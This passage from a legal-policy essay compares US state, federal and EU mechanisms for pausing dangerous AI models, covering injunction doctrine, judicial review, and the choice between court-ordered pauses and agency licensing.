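- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act provides for evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers of advanced models get approval before release.
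- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would not start for 18 months.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what evidence | How fast | The courts' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's letter | A judge, if the attorney general asks | Independent evaluators' reports | Days or weeks | Decide first; appeals follow |
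| California working group | State officials | Testing, incident reports and the company's refusal to act | At once | Review afterwards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | The department's finding of catastrophic capability | At once | Review afterwards |
| September Senate plan | Federal officials | A finding that the model is unsafe | Before release | Hear the company's challenge |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce regulator | Evaluations | When the regulator acts | Review afterwards |
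| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator | Evaluations before approval | No release until approval | Review of a refusal |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce regulator | Evaluators inside the company | When the regulator acts | Review afterwards |

"Review afterwards" assumes the ordinary rules for challenging government decisions apply. But Congress can narrow those rules, as it did for export controls, so a law's wording on judicial review could matter as much to a developer as the power to block a model.

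### What the laws already passed allow

California's SB 53, the frontier model law that took effect in January 2026, lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty against a large developer that violates its own published safety framework. The law does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

An attorney general who wanted an injunction could argue that the violation was also an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Suppose a developer promised in its framework not to release a model with a certain hacking ability until outside testers had approved the safeguards. If the developer prepared to release one anyway, a judge could order it to keep its promise. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

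A stronger law could borrow SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition sets no minimum probability, so lawyers would argue over what "material" means. The break-ins of 2026, the best evidence anyone has, would probably fall well short of the definition.

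New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and made the rest similar to SB 53. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

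California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closest in either state to allowing a court-ordered pause. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction before anyone was hurt.

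Anthropic has become more willing to let courts act before a disaster. In a letter about SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm was "still a vector for overreach". Its 2026 proposal is narrower because the attorney general would act on evaluators' findings about catastrophic risk, while SB 1047 allowed an injunction for any violation. But the proposal also goes further, by letting a judge halt development as well as release.

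### How a statute changes the judge's test

A new law could change what the government has to prove, and the change would be larger in a California court than in a federal one.

In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, the hazardous waste case, the California Supreme Court explained why the state's judges presume harm to the public when a statute specifically authorizes the government's injunction. Lawmakers who ban an activity and provide for injunctions against it have already decided that it harms the public, so a judge does not need to decide that again.

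This could help when the risk of catastrophe is small. For example, a statute might forbid the release of any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing mass casualties, and evaluators might put a new model's chance at 1 in 200. The attorney general would only have to show that the model probably exceeds the limit, even though there is a 99.5% chance of no disaster. The judge would then presume harm to the public.

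The developer could still rebut the presumption by showing grave or irreparable harm to itself. A year-long pause of a flagship model would surely meet that standard, but a two-week pause might not, so the presumption would help the state most when it seeks a short pause.

*IT Corp.* concerns violations of a law, so legislators would need to prohibit some conduct as well as create a procedure for pausing a model. If a statute only allowed the attorney general to ask a court for a pause, the judge would have to work out what the developer had done wrong.

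The Supreme Court is less willing to read a relaxed test into a statute. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the National Labor Relations Board sought an order making Starbucks rehire seven Memphis workers it had fired during a union campaign. Federal labor law lets judges grant the board temporary relief that is "just and proper." The lower courts required the board to show only that it had reasonable cause to believe Starbucks had broken the law and that an order was just and proper. Justice Thomas, writing for eight justices, held that the board had to meet the ordinary four-part test from *Winter* because Congress had not clearly replaced it. Justice Jackson, writing separately, thought the labor law showed that Congress wanted judges to defer more to the board.

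Courts would therefore still apply *Winter* under a federal AI law that simply let the Commerce Department seek an injunction. In the example, the department could prove that the model exceeded the legal limit and still lose, because a 1 in 200 chance of disaster does not make irreparable harm "likely". Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that exposing the public to the forbidden risk is itself irreparable harm.

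A flat ban can go further by taking away judges' discretion. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save a small fish, the snail darter, because the Endangered Species Act did not let judges weigh the cost. Congress soon exempted the dam. If lawmakers wrote an equally strict rule for AI and a court used it to block a popular model, they might face similar pressure to exempt the model.

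### Europe's power to act without a judge

The European Union chose an agency, the European Commission, to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to do so since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and it can require access to a model to test it or have independent experts do so. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risk.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are requests in the Act's wording, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

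The Commission can do all of this without a court order. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's courts in Luxembourg, but suing does not automatically suspend them. The developer has to ask for a suspension and show that it is urgent, much as the Trump administration had to ask the Ninth Circuit to suspend Judge Robart's order in 2017.

These powers may still be slow, because the Commission would normally gather information, evaluate the model and talk to the developer first. They also mainly cover models on the European market. The Commission could do little about a developer that used a model only inside its American offices, whereas Anthropic's proposal would let a California judge stop that use.

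### Objections and replies

One objection is that judges are too slow and know too little about AI. Courts have taken between one day and several weeks to rule on comparable requests, while an AI agent can break into a company's computers in hours. A statute could set a deadline for the ruling, and it could also let an official act first. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for instance, the US attorney general can approve emergency surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar AI law could let an official pause a model for a week while a judge considered the evidence.

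Under such a law, the evaluators would test the model and the judge would check whether they had worked carefully and independently, so judges would not need to become AI experts. This check would be much easier than weighing a chief executive's prediction about the future of AI, though two good evaluators might still disagree.

Political misuse is harder to guard against. California elects its attorney general, and an ambitious one might target an unpopular company. Having to prove the case to a judge offers real protection. Rozenshtein, writing about the June export order against Anthropic, argued that if the government intends to switch models on and off, Congress must provide meaningful standards and a defined process. He noted that only days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed a power to block dangerous models, but with safeguards against "political favoritism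 or arbitrary decisions".

A judge can reject a weak case but cannot easily correct selective enforcement. If three companies had equally dangerous models and the attorney general sued only one, the order against that company might be justified but still unfair. Favoritism would be easier to see if the law used the same evaluators and the same limit for every large developer, and if the state had to explain publicly why it had not acted on an evaluator's warning.

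The last objection is that states should not make these decisions at all. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought to override state AI laws, and Newsom's office attacked it in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). An executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute. Congress can, but the three main bills before it would leave stronger state laws in force.

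Developers could also argue that California would be regulating the whole country. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states.

However, fifty different state standards would be a burden, and a dangerous model can cause harm across state lines. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

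### A court's pause or an agency's license

A licensing rule requires a developer to wait until an agency is satisfied before releasing its model. With a court-ordered pause, the developer may release the model unless the government proves its case. Unclear evidence therefore usually prevents a release under licensing but not in court.

The MONITOR Act would create such a system for advanced models. A proposed California initiative would instead license companies. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, a state commission would issue and revoke annual certifications, and in limited circumstances could delay an expansion of a model's capabilities. The commission could also issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm.

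Licensing suits a technology that changes slowly. The Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard new drug application in about ten months, but OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within five months. An agency that took ten months to review every model would delay many harmless ones, while a court would consider only those that an evaluator had flagged. However, a judge might see only one model in a career and would lack the experience of agency staff who had examined dozens.

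A licensing requirement would also be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge, at least if it covered publishing code or weights. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government would have to go to court to stop a release, which is one of the safeguards that the licensing system in *Bernstein* lacked.

A license would have the large advantage of giving members of the public a government decision to challenge, as environmental groups did in 1984 when they stopped the release of altered bacteria that federal officials had approved. A nonprofit with standing could ask a court to suspend a model's license even if the attorney general did not want to sue. Under Anthropic's plan, by contrast, the model could stay in use if the attorney general ignored an evaluator's warning.

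The choice matters most for open-weight models. A developer that needed a license could not lawfully publish the weights until the agency approved them. A court could protect the public equally well only if the evaluators warned the attorney general, and the judge ruled, before the developer published the weights.
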